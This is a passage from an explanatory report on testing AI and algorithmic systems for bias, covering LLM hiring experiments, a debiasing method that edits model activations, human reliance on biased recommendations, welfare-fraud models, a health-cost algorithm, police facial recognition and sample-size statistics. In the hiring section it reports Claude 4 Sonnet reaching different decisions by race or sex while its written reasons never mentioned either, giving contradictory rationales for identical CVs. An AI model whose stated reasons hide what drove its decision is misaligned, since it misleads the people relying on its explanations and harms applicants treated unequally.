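The Meta details made the models more selective, which could itself widen a gap. Mistral's interview rate fell from 87% to 40%, so many more candidates were close to the cutoff, where a small advantage can change the decision. But this explains only part of the increase in Mistral's racial gap, from 1.9 points to 11.6. If the candidates' scores formed a bell curve and a Black-sounding name always raised the score by the same amount, the fall in the interview rate would have widened the gap to less than 4 points.

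### Selective hiring and written reasons

The effect of the Meta details also depended on whether the model gave its reasoning first. When Karvonen and Marks asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, the racial gap almost disappeared for Gemini. They describe the gap as eliminated in general, but their figures still show GPT-4o favouring Black candidates by 3.8 points.

They then told the models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Average racial gaps of about 5 to 8 points appeared in all three commercial models, even though the models were still giving reasons. (For this part, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

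A difference in percentage points can understate a gap when few people are selected. With one of the four instructions, GPT-4o chose 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White candidates for interviews. The difference is only 6.3 points, but White candidates were half as likely to be chosen, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. For example, it accepted a Black woman named Tamika Williams, saying that skills from her government career would transfer to Meta. It rejected a White man named Todd Baker with the same CV, and one reason it gave was that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Either explanation would look reasonable to a manager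 who saw only one.

### How far instructions and other remedies helped

None of the four instructions reliably prevented a gap when the prompt included the Meta details. Averaged over seven models, the racial gap was 6.4 points with the most effective instruction and 8.5 with the least effective, the long statement about fairness. The most effective instruction also varied by model. GPT-4o's gap was 1.3 points with the brief legal reminder and 9.6 with an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, while Mistral's was 14.4 with the legal reminder.

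The instructions may have reduced the gaps, but these results cannot show whether they did, because Karvonen and Marks included one in every prompt. Each rate for a single instruction comes from only about 220 to 240 applications, so small differences between instructions are unreliable.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) later found the same weakness when it tested five models with Japanese prompts, companies and CVs. All five favoured women, even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

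Removing names is not a complete solution either. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in a university alumni group. When given the details about Meta, Mistral selected candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, for interviews 7.6 percentage points more often than candidates linked to Georgetown and Emory, whose students are mostly White. The universities also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole gap.

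A more effective remedy changed the model's internal calculations. At each stage of processing, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Karvonen and Marks averaged the vectors for examples about Black people and for examples about White people. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, u, associated with race. They also calculated a neutral value, b, halfway between the two groups along that direction. Then they adjusted every vector, v, as follows:

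new v = v − (v · u − b)u

The term v · u measures how far the vector lies along the race direction. The formula moves that component to the neutral point and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. They did the same for sex.

With the Meta details, the treatment cut Mistral's average racial gap from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 points in favour of White candidates. It also nearly removed the gap between universities, which supports the view that race was at least partly responsible. Across the four models that Karvonen and Marks treated, average gaps stayed below 2.5 points.

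As a side effect, the method lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points and raised the share of candidates that model selected for interviews from 54% to 67%. To use the method, an employer needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell models as an online service do not usually provide.

Vohra and Ravikiran report more reassuring results, which do not contradict these findings. They tested newer models but used very short prompts, much like the simple version on which older models had also done well. Their results are good evidence that current models show little bias with very short prompts, but weaker evidence about prompts containing several pages of company material.

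### Short tests and longer answers

Some well-known bias tests ask models about stereotypes instead of job applicants. One is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. In one item, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using it. The text does not include the answer, so a model that answers "the grandfather" is relying on a stereotype. Another version adds the missing information, and the model should then give a definite answer even if it contradicts the stereotype.

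Testers need both BBQ questions whose context leaves the answer unclear and questions whose context supplies it. A model that always replied that it could not tell would get a perfect score on the first kind and zero on the second. A model that did well on both might still treat job applicants unequally. Lukk observes that benchmarks like BBQ mostly measure how models portray groups rather than how they distribute money or jobs.

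*Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined whether short "trick tests" predict bias in realistic writing. The researchers gave seven models three such tests, which measured whether the models associated occupations with men or women. They also had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English, and measured the same kind of bias in those texts.

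The short tests were no help in choosing a model. The model that looked least biased on them was also the least biased in realistic writing only as often as chance would predict, which is about one time in seven with seven models. The study covered one type of stereotype and a few models that are now old, so other short tests may still be informative, but a developer should check whether a test predicts behaviour in use before relying on it.

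Most people who use a chatbot want help for themselves, and are more likely to ask it to write their own CV than to screen someone else's. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study by OpenAI, therefore looks at bias towards the user. Some chatbots remember a user's name, so they could answer the same request differently for a user called Ashley than for one called Anthony.

A tester who changes the user's name can cleanly compare only a single reply, not a whole conversation. If the chatbot's first reply changes, the user might have written something else next, and the two conversations are no longer comparable. OpenAI's researchers warn that differences too subtle for any one user to detect could reinforce stereotypes when hundreds of millions of people use the same chatbot.

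### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often have a person review a program's recommendations, but testing the model alone leaves that person out. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested whether people would correct a biased recommendation. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States online, had them choose candidates for 16 occupations, and analyzed usable data from 528 of them.

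Each participant saw five CVs at a time and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All four were men with similar qualifications. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, which tested whether participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

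Participants first chose without help, then saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. Wilson and colleagues had set the recommendations in advance. Some of the moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates at the same rate as the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested. The rest favoured the other group at that rate. The table shows how often participants chose two White candidates and one from the other group.

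| AI recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly candidates from the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices closely matched the recommendations, with no statistically significant differences. When the system recommended only one group, participants resisted slightly but still followed it about 85% to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor.

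Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. This seemed to make them up to 13 percentage points more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. But none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such training would help.

The experiment probably overstates how readily recruiters would follow bad advice. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could easily use a recommendation to break a tie without rejecting a better applicant. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. But employers sometimes have to choose quickly between similar candidates, and each participant saw only a few decisions, which would make a pattern of bias hard to notice. A company that relies on human review should test its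 recruiters and software together, using paired CVs that the recruiters do not know are tests.

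## Records of systems in use

Deployment records are the logs, case files and complaints that build up while a system informs real decisions. They cover what a laboratory test leaves out, such as where an operator installs the system, what staff do with its output, and what happens to people afterwards. Similarly, an employer can test its recruiters with invented CVs, but it needs its hiring records to find out whom it turned away.

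The main weakness of records from systems in use is that an organisation often learns the true outcome only for the people its system selected. A lender, for example, cannot know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

### Fraud checks and the claims nobody opens

Suppose a council uses software to choose which benefit claims to investigate. The council receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B, and 100 claims in each group are fraudulent. Investigators open only the claims that the software flags, and they always judge correctly whether a claim is fraudulent.

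| | Group A | Group B | Does the council know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fraudulent | 80 | 20 | Yes |
| Flagged, honest | 120 | 30 | Yes |
| Not flagged, fraudulent | 20 | 80 | No |
| Not flagged, honest | 780 | 870 | No |

In the council's files, the software's precision is 40% in both groups, so 60% of investigations in each group find no fraud. But the software misses 20% of the fraud in group A and 80% in group B. It also flags 120 of 900 honest claimants in group A and 30 of 900 in group B, which makes an honest claimant in group A four times as likely to be investigated.

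The council knows it investigates group A more often, but its files seem to justify this because they record 80 fraudulent claimants in group A and only 20 in group B. If the council counts every claim it did not investigate as honest, the fraud rate appears to be 8% in group A and 2% in group B. A new model trained on those files would rate group A as four times as risky and direct investigators back to the same people.

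The council could fix this by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. It would expect to find fraud in about 2.5% of group A's claims and 8.4% of group B's. Applying those rates to all the unflagged claims gives the missing 20 and 80 fraud cases. The investigators should not know which claims came from the random sample, since they might look harder at claims the software had flagged. The drawback of random checks is that most of the people investigated will have done nothing wrong.

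### A health programme that predicted the wrong thing

Sometimes an organisation has recorded an outcome for everyone, but that outcome measures the wrong thing. American health systems buy software to identify patients with complex needs, who then get extra help managing their illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The software used insurance claims but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

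The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Cost seems a sensible stand-in for need, since sick people's care usually costs more, and insurers already record it for everyone.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both races. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their test results showed more uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure and poorly managed diabetes.

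The two findings are consistent because the health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill, by about $1,800 a year for people with the same number of chronic conditions. For example, of two patients with the same kidney disease, one might get $10,000 of treatment a year and the other, who struggles to get to a clinic, might get $7,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give the second patient a lower score.

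This software would therefore have passed a bias test against the recorded label, actual cost, because its scores were calibrated to cost for both races. A more accurate model would not have helped, since even perfect predictions of cost would reproduce the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem only because they could link the scores to medical records and compare them with patients' health.

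To estimate how much the gap in health mattered, they then simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14% of patients with the top 3% of scores when the model predicted cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The increase was smaller than in the simulation, which used patients' recorded illnesses rather than predictions of them. The software's developer confirmed the original problem in its own national data. A version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced by 84% the excess illness of Black patients compared with White patients who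 had the same score.

The count of chronic conditions also comes from records and has a similar flaw. Doctors can miss conditions in patients they rarely see, so some Black patients were probably sicker than their records showed. If so, the study understates the gap.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Welfare fraud models can have both problems. Their training data cover only the claims that someone chose to investigate, and the label is the investigator's conclusion.

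Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased model, Smart Check, to select social assistance applications for closer review. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model learned from historical data and used 15 data points, and an enforcement employee checked each application it selected. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, hired consultants, and sought the views of a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project.

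Early tests found that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies those groups as migrants and men. In response, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others.

Suppose the old files cover 100 migrants and 100 Dutch nationals, and investigators had marked 40 of the migrants and 20 of the Dutch nationals as suspicious. If the developers count each marked migrant as three-eighths of a case, the 40 count as 15. The suspicious share among migrants becomes 15 out of 75, or 20%, the same as for Dutch nationals. A model trained on the reweighted files is less likely to treat signs of being a migrant as signs of fraud.

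The city analysed the corrected model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality, and its entry in the register listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach. It then ran a pilot on live applications in 2023. The model was still biased, but it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw and found that the model was also no more effective than the caseworkers it was meant to help. The city scrapped the model after the pilot.

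One likely reason for the reversal is that the developers had chosen the weights to suit the old files. Those files covered people whom caseworkers had decided to investigate, a different population from new applicants, and weights that balance one population can overcorrect in another. The X-ray models that were fair in Boston but unfair elsewhere had a similar problem. Chance may also have contributed, since a short pilot produces few wrong flags in any one group.

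The Amsterdam pilot is good evidence that a correction can pass every test on historical data and still fail on the next applicants. It is weaker evidence that the city was right to return to caseworkers, who may also be biased. To settle that, the city would need to measure how often caseworkers wrongly investigate each group, in the same way it did for the algorithm.

Outsiders know this because the city released several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. Few agencies have been as open, and some had no bias tests to release. Lighthouse Reports says in the methodology for its investigation that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

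### The UK welfare department's analyses

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions did test its model but disclosed much less. The model flags possibly fraudulent requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An official reviews the requests it flags.

In February 2024 the department carried out a fairness analysis, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained under freedom of information law. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not analysed race, sex, religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy or gender reassignment. It considered it reasonable to keep using the model, mainly because a human always makes the final decision.

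The released papers left out which age groups and nationalities the model wrongly selected more often, and whether disabled people fared better or worse than others. Officials said publishing this would help fraudsters game the system. That concern is reasonable for the model's inputs, but it is harder to see how a fraudster could use the fact that, say, the model makes more mistakes about people over 55. Without knowing the direction and size of a gap, nobody outside the department can judge who is being harmed or whether a later version has improved. In Amsterdam, the direction of the gap was the most informative result.

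The department also needs separate evidence to support its reliance on human review. In the University of Washington experiment, people usually followed biased recommendations about job candidates. Even if officials correct every mistake, claimants may have to wait for money while they do so.

The department already has a way to avoid selective labels. It reviews a random sample of benefit claims to estimate how much it loses to fraud and error each year. Reviewing a similar sample of requests for advances would show whom the model misses, provided enough claimants gave their ethnicity and other characteristics, but many do not.

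### Two error rates from the same cameras

When police use live face recognition, they log each alert and delete the faces of passers-by who did not trigger one. From these records they can calculate two error rates, which can give opposite impressions.

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live facial recognition at 43 locations from June to October 2026. According to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and generated 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is the number of wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%.

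Both figures are correct. A passer-by had about a 1 in 153,000 chance of causing a false alert, and this rate per face is the right one for judging the risk to a shopper on one trip. About 1 in 32 alerts was for the wrong person, so an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the share of alerts instead.

Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations had produced one false alert and no matches partway through.

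| | Western Australia, full trial | London stations, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | Over 330,000 |
| Correct alerts | 283 | 0 |
| False alerts | 9 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | 0.00065% | 0.0003% |
| Share of alerts that were false | 3.1% | 100% |

Per face scanned, the station cameras look twice as accurate, but their only alert was wrong. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the total later passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the system. The police cannot tell whether nobody on the watchlist used those stations or the software failed to recognise those who did, because they do not know who walked past. This is another example of selective labels, since police check alerts but have no record of missed matches.

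The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If the same cameras scanned the same number of faces somewhere with twice as many wanted people, the share would fall by nearly half with no change to the software. A fall over time therefore does not by itself show that the technology has improved. The South West Londoner calculates from deployment records that the share of false alerts in London fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. A better algorithm is the most natural explanation for such a large fall, but the police also changed their watchlists and the places they visited, and the 2020 figure comes from only three deployments.

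### Eight false alerts out of ten

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in London between September 2024 and September 2025. The system generated ten false alerts, and eight were for Black people.

The Metropolitan Police reads these figures as a success. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests, none of them after a false alert, and a false alert rate of 0.0003% of faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten people who were wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. The force's annual report, as quoted by the BBC, attributes the ethnic imbalance to "a very small sample size" and says it is not statistically significant.

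The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) called it disturbing that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black. It also objects to scanning millions of people who are not suspected of anything, an objection that would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

If the cameras were equally likely to misidentify anyone, the expected Black share of false alerts would equal the Black share of the people scanned, which nobody recorded. The table therefore gives the probability that eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people under four assumptions about that share, treating each false alert as independent.

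| Black share of people scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London's population in the 2021 census) | 1 in 260,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 630 |
| 40% | 1 in 81 |
| 50% | 1 in 18 |

By the usual standard, which treats a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 1 time in 20, the imbalance is insignificant only if about half of the people scanned were Black. Some crowds may have come close to that, but an average near half across London is unlikely. The force may have compared the false alerts with something else, such as the mix of people on its watchlists. A small sample makes the size of a gap uncertain, but eight out of ten can still be strong evidence that a gap exists.

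The size of the disparity is very uncertain. If Black people were a share s of everyone scanned, their rate of false alerts per face was 4 × (1 − s) / s times the rate for everyone else. This ratio is 16 if s is 20% and 4 if s is 50%. One more false alert for a White person would have changed either figure considerably.

These counts also cannot show what causes a difference in false alerts. The algorithm may give higher scores to pairs of Black faces. But if half of the people on a watchlist are Black and a third are White, a Black passer-by also has 50% more potential lookalikes on it than a White passer-by. Black passers-by would then cause more false alerts even if the algorithm were equally accurate for both groups.

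Where police send the cameras also affects who is exposed to false alerts. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly, counted 231 deployments in 2025. Of these, 145 were in wards with a smaller share of White residents than the London average, and 86 were in wards with a larger share. The Metropolitan Police says it sends cameras to places with more crime. Whatever the reason, residents of the first group of wards pass the cameras more often, so they run more risk of a false alert at any given error rate.

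A count of false alerts also leaves out people whom the software recognised correctly but whom police had no reason to arrest. Garbett reports that in 2025 officers arrested 1,130 people and stopped another 925 without taking further action. Many of the 925 were probably on the watchlist for a legitimate reason, since it includes sex offenders whom officers check for breaches of court orders. Because these stops are not errors, a bias test that looks only at errors would miss any ethnic imbalance among them.

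Individual stops can be bad even when the average stop is short. In February 2024, before the period the annual report covers, the cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that tries to protect young people from knife crime. Officers held him for 30 minutes outside London Bridge station. Thompson and Big Brother Watch took the Metropolitan Police to court over its use of the technology, and the force won in 2026. In its statement on the judgment, the force reported 12 false alerts in 2025, slightly more than in the annual report because the two cover different months.

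### What the police in Western Australia deleted

In the first three months of the Western Australian trial, the cameras scanned 905,117 faces and made eight of the trial's nine false alerts. Police linked those eight to darker skin tones, poor lighting and low-quality reference photographs, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), which draws on a report by Yahoo News Australia. RTRFM, a Perth radio station, reported 209 alerts for the same period, which means 3.8% were false. Only one of the 83 later alerts was false. The police may have chosen better photographs or brighter locations, but the difference could also be due to chance.

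The police explanation is based on the images and lighting that officers had, so a laboratory could not have supplied it. But it does not establish a gap between groups. To do that, the force would need a false alert rate by ethnicity, which it cannot calculate without knowing how many of the 905,117 people had darker skin. It had deleted their images at once, which protects the privacy of people who are not under suspicion.

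The force could address this without storing images of anyone's face. Observers could estimate the make-up of the crowd for a few minutes in every hour, or volunteers from each group could walk past the cameras, as they did in the National Physical Laboratory's tests. The force could also use its existing records to publish the share of alerts that were wrong for each ethnic group, although with nine errors the results would be very imprecise.

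The force points to British and American tests that found little variation between groups in controlled conditions. A WA Government privacy assessment records that the planned software was from NEC, which also supplies the Metropolitan Police. But the British laboratory recruited its volunteers in the UK, so its results may not hold for Aboriginal Australians, and controlled conditions exclude the poor lighting that police blamed.

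The state's police commissioner, Col Blanch, stressed that none of the nine people was arrested or complained. Each of them had an encounter with officers, however, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. London officers chose not to stop four of the ten people in the same position. The numbers are tiny, but they give some reason to doubt that officers will catch most errors by glancing at the screen.

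Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate. Lauren Perry, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, warns that such figures can give a false impression of how well the system tells wanted people from everyone else. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, complains that police forces publish hardly any audited data from live trials. The force will evaluate its trial internally.

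More accurate software will make bias in false alerts harder to measure from records like these. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, fixed cameras scanned almost half a million people and made one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police. Statewatch's *England* (2026) notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. One false alert is too few to compare groups, and at that rate it would take years to collect even ten. Statewatch wants to prohibit most police use of the technology, but it expects arguments based on biased errors to become less convincing as accuracy improves.

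Missed matches can be counted only in a test with known participants. In a summary of two studies of its own system, Essex Police (2026) says that the software was better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than any other group. A study from Cambridge found the difference statistically significant, while the National Physical Laboratory did not. If the difference is real, a wanted Black man is more likely to be caught than a wanted White man who walks past the same camera. If the software missed one of them, police records would show the correct arrest of the other but not the missed match.

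### Rite Aid and errors that nobody counted

Some operators keep no useful record of their mistakes, so outsiders have to compile one. As of March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match had been documented in the United States, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video of the suspect showed a woman who was not pregnant.

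Cases like this prove that the harm happens and often show how, but they cannot show how often. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in five years, and nobody knows how many were mistaken, because a wrongful arrest usually becomes known only if the person can prove it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. After false matches, staff followed, confronted or searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

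According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid enrolled suspects from blurry security footage and phone pictures, gave staff little training, and did not test the system's accuracy before installing it or track false positives afterwards. The commission could still recognise many of the alerts as false. In one five-day period, for example, the system matched a single enrolled image more than 900 times in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, more stores than one person could have visited in that time.

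Rite Aid had not recorded its customers' ethnicity, so the FTC compared stores by the ethnic make-up of the surrounding area. Stores in mainly Black and Asian areas had higher rates of false positives than stores in mainly White ones. This method is practical when records are missing, but it is imprecise. The FTC could not tell from a store's location who had triggered an alert, and stores may have differed in their cameras or in how many suspects they enrolled.

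The evidence about where Rite Aid put the cameras is firmer. About 80% of its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Customers in those areas would have faced more false accusations even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone. The FTC did not have to decide how much each cause contributed, because it brought the case under a law against unfair business practices, not a discrimination law, and could rely on the harm to customers and the company's failure to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

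## Small samples, missing group data and other statistical limits

The police in Western Australia recorded too few false alerts to compare ethnic groups, and controlled tests have the same difficulty when errors are rare. Testers often report "no statistically significant difference" between groups, which means that chance could plausibly have produced the gap they measured, not that there is no gap. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods that uses simulated patients, gives three possible explanations for a clean audit, all of which produce the same printed result: there may be no gap, the auditor may have looked at the wrong characteristics, or a group may have been too small for the test to detect anything.

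### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a gap of a given size if the gap is real. Testers commonly aim for 80%. If the true error rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, and a result counts as significant at the usual 5% level, the number of independent cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The term in square brackets measures how much the two observed rates vary by chance. A gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and adding 0.84 gives an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold.

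Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 cases per group, while distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500, although one rate is double the other in both comparisons. With only 500 cases per group, a test would detect the difference between 1% and 2% about a quarter of the time.

When comparing error rates, only cases where the error could occur count toward the sample size. For false negatives, these are the patients who are ill. If a tenth of patients are ill, a tester comparing false negative rates of 1% and 2% needs about 23,000 patients per group to get 2,300 who are ill. Extra data on the larger group helps only a little. Even with unlimited ill patients from the group with the 1% rate, the tester would need about 1,500 from the group with the 2% rate.

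A test that produces only a handful of errors has very little power to detect bias. The Metropolitan Police says its live face recognition showed no statistically significant bias at a threshold of 0.6 or higher in an earlier National Physical Laboratory test. Fussey objected that this conclusion rests on "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. If seven errors were divided between two groups of equal size, the difference would be statistically significant only if all seven fell in one group. If one group's true error rate were twice the other's, the test would find a significant difference about 6% of the time. Even if the rate were ten times as high, it would find one only about half the time.

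### When a group has no errors

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence. For example, 300 cases without an error support a claim that the rate is 1% or less. ISO/IEC (2021), the general standard on testing biometric systems, includes this rule and another for tests that do find errors. To be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one, a tester needs at least 30 errors, and to be within 10%, about 260.

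In the test of the UK police database software, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White people. The National Physical Laboratory called the variation at this threshold "too small to be assessed as statistically significant".

If each volunteer was the subject of about the same number of searches, roughly 590 of the 3,914 searches for people not in the gallery were for Black women, and about seven of those returned a false positive. About 1,640 were for White people, and none of those did. The searches were not independent, but if they had been, and the two groups had equal error rates, the chance of all seven false positives falling on Black women would have been about 1 in 11,000.

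### Several photographs of one person

The 3,914 searches used photographs of only 401 people. If the software mistakes one woman for somebody in the gallery, it will probably do so with several of her photographs, so the seven false positives may have come from two or three women. ISO/IEC warns that ten pairs of photographs from each of 100 people give less certainty than one pair from each of 1,000.

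At a threshold of 0.8, the laboratory found a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The estimate used about 590 searches, but about 130 independent searches would have given the same standard error.

For White people at a threshold of 0.85, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the false positive rate of about 0.2% if every search counts as independent, and 1.8% if only the 168 volunteers do. With the 1.8% limit, the results at this threshold cannot rule out equal rates. But at 0.75, the same photographs produced false positives in 38.5% of searches for Black women and 2.4% of searches for White people, and the gap was also large at 0.8. Probably the gap persists at 0.85 and the test was too small to measure it.

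The laboratory considers a system equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, so a system is more likely to pass a smaller test. The Home Office says the replacement algorithm can be used at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The laboratory found no false positives at those settings, but its test included only 60 Black women, so the upper limit on their false positive rate is 5% if each woman counts once. The wide gap between the scores of true and false matches is more reassuring than the absence of errors.

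Tests that compare photographs in pairs have a worse version of the problem, because each photograph appears in many pairs. Five photographs each of 50 people make about 31,000 pairs. Fogliato, Patil and Perona simulated such tests in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023). They found that confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for the true error rate, were too narrow when calculated as if the pairs were independent. In one example, such intervals could have led a tester to conclude that one of two equally accurate algorithms was worse. The intervals became even less reliable when more people were added to the test.

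Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which still works when errors are rare, and widen it to allow for repeated use of the same people. They advise against some popular methods that resample the data, and show that any resampling can fail when errors are very rare. If a test found no errors, every resample also has none, so the interval has zero width. Their study does not cover searches of a whole database.

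According to ISO/IEC, taking several photographs of each person often gives a more precise result than spending the same money on recruiting slightly more people. Its standard requires testers to estimate the uncertainty in their results, but not to report it.

### Showing that a gap is small

A tester can use an equivalence test to support a claim that two groups have similar error rates. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The test assumes that the true gap is larger than the margin unless the data show otherwise. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends calculating a 95% confidence interval for the gap and checking that all of it lies inside the margin.

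The table applies this to four imaginary tests with a margin of one percentage point.

| Cases per group | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference? | Shown to be under one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0% and 2.4% | −1.4 to 2.2 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 2.0% and 2.1% | −0.5 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 2.0% and 2.4% | 0.1 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 | 2.0% and 4.0% | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes | No |

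With 500 cases per group, the tester finds no significant difference but cannot conclude that the groups are alike. With 20,000 cases per group and the same measured rates, the tester can conclude that the gap is real but small enough to accept. An equivalence test on a small sample will usually fail, which gives a vendor a reason to recruit more people.

The tester has to set the margin before seeing the data, as *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains. Otherwise they could pick a margin wide enough to pass. The choice of margin also depends on the harm. For rare errors, a limit on the ratio between the groups' error rates makes more sense, because a margin of one percentage point would allow a rate of 0.9% in one group and 0.01% in another.

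Anterior, whose software reviews requests for US health insurers to approve treatment in advance, tested its own product this way. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) checks whether the confidence interval for each gap in error rates falls within a tolerance band set beforehand. It does not require equal approval rates, because medical needs may differ between groups. A company that assesses itself also chooses its own tolerance band, so outsiders should ask how it set the band.

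### Many comparisons and shrinking groups

A tester who compares enough groups will eventually find a significant gap by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 has to meet a level of 0.25%. The stricter level reduces the power to detect real gaps, so telling a 1% error rate from 2% would take about 4,400 cases per group instead of 2,300. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps.

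The National Physical Laboratory made about a dozen main comparisons and did not adjust its significance level for the number of them. It noted that stricter significance levels make it easier to miss a real difference, which is a reasonable concern in a test meant to protect people. The gap in false positives between Black women and Black men was large enough to survive a correction, but the gap between women and men overall was not. Chance alone would produce an overall gap that large about 2.5% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons would require less than 0.42%.

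Testing combinations of characteristics adds comparisons and shrinks the groups. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands make 48 combinations, so a test of 10,000 people would average about 200 per combination, with far fewer in the rarest.

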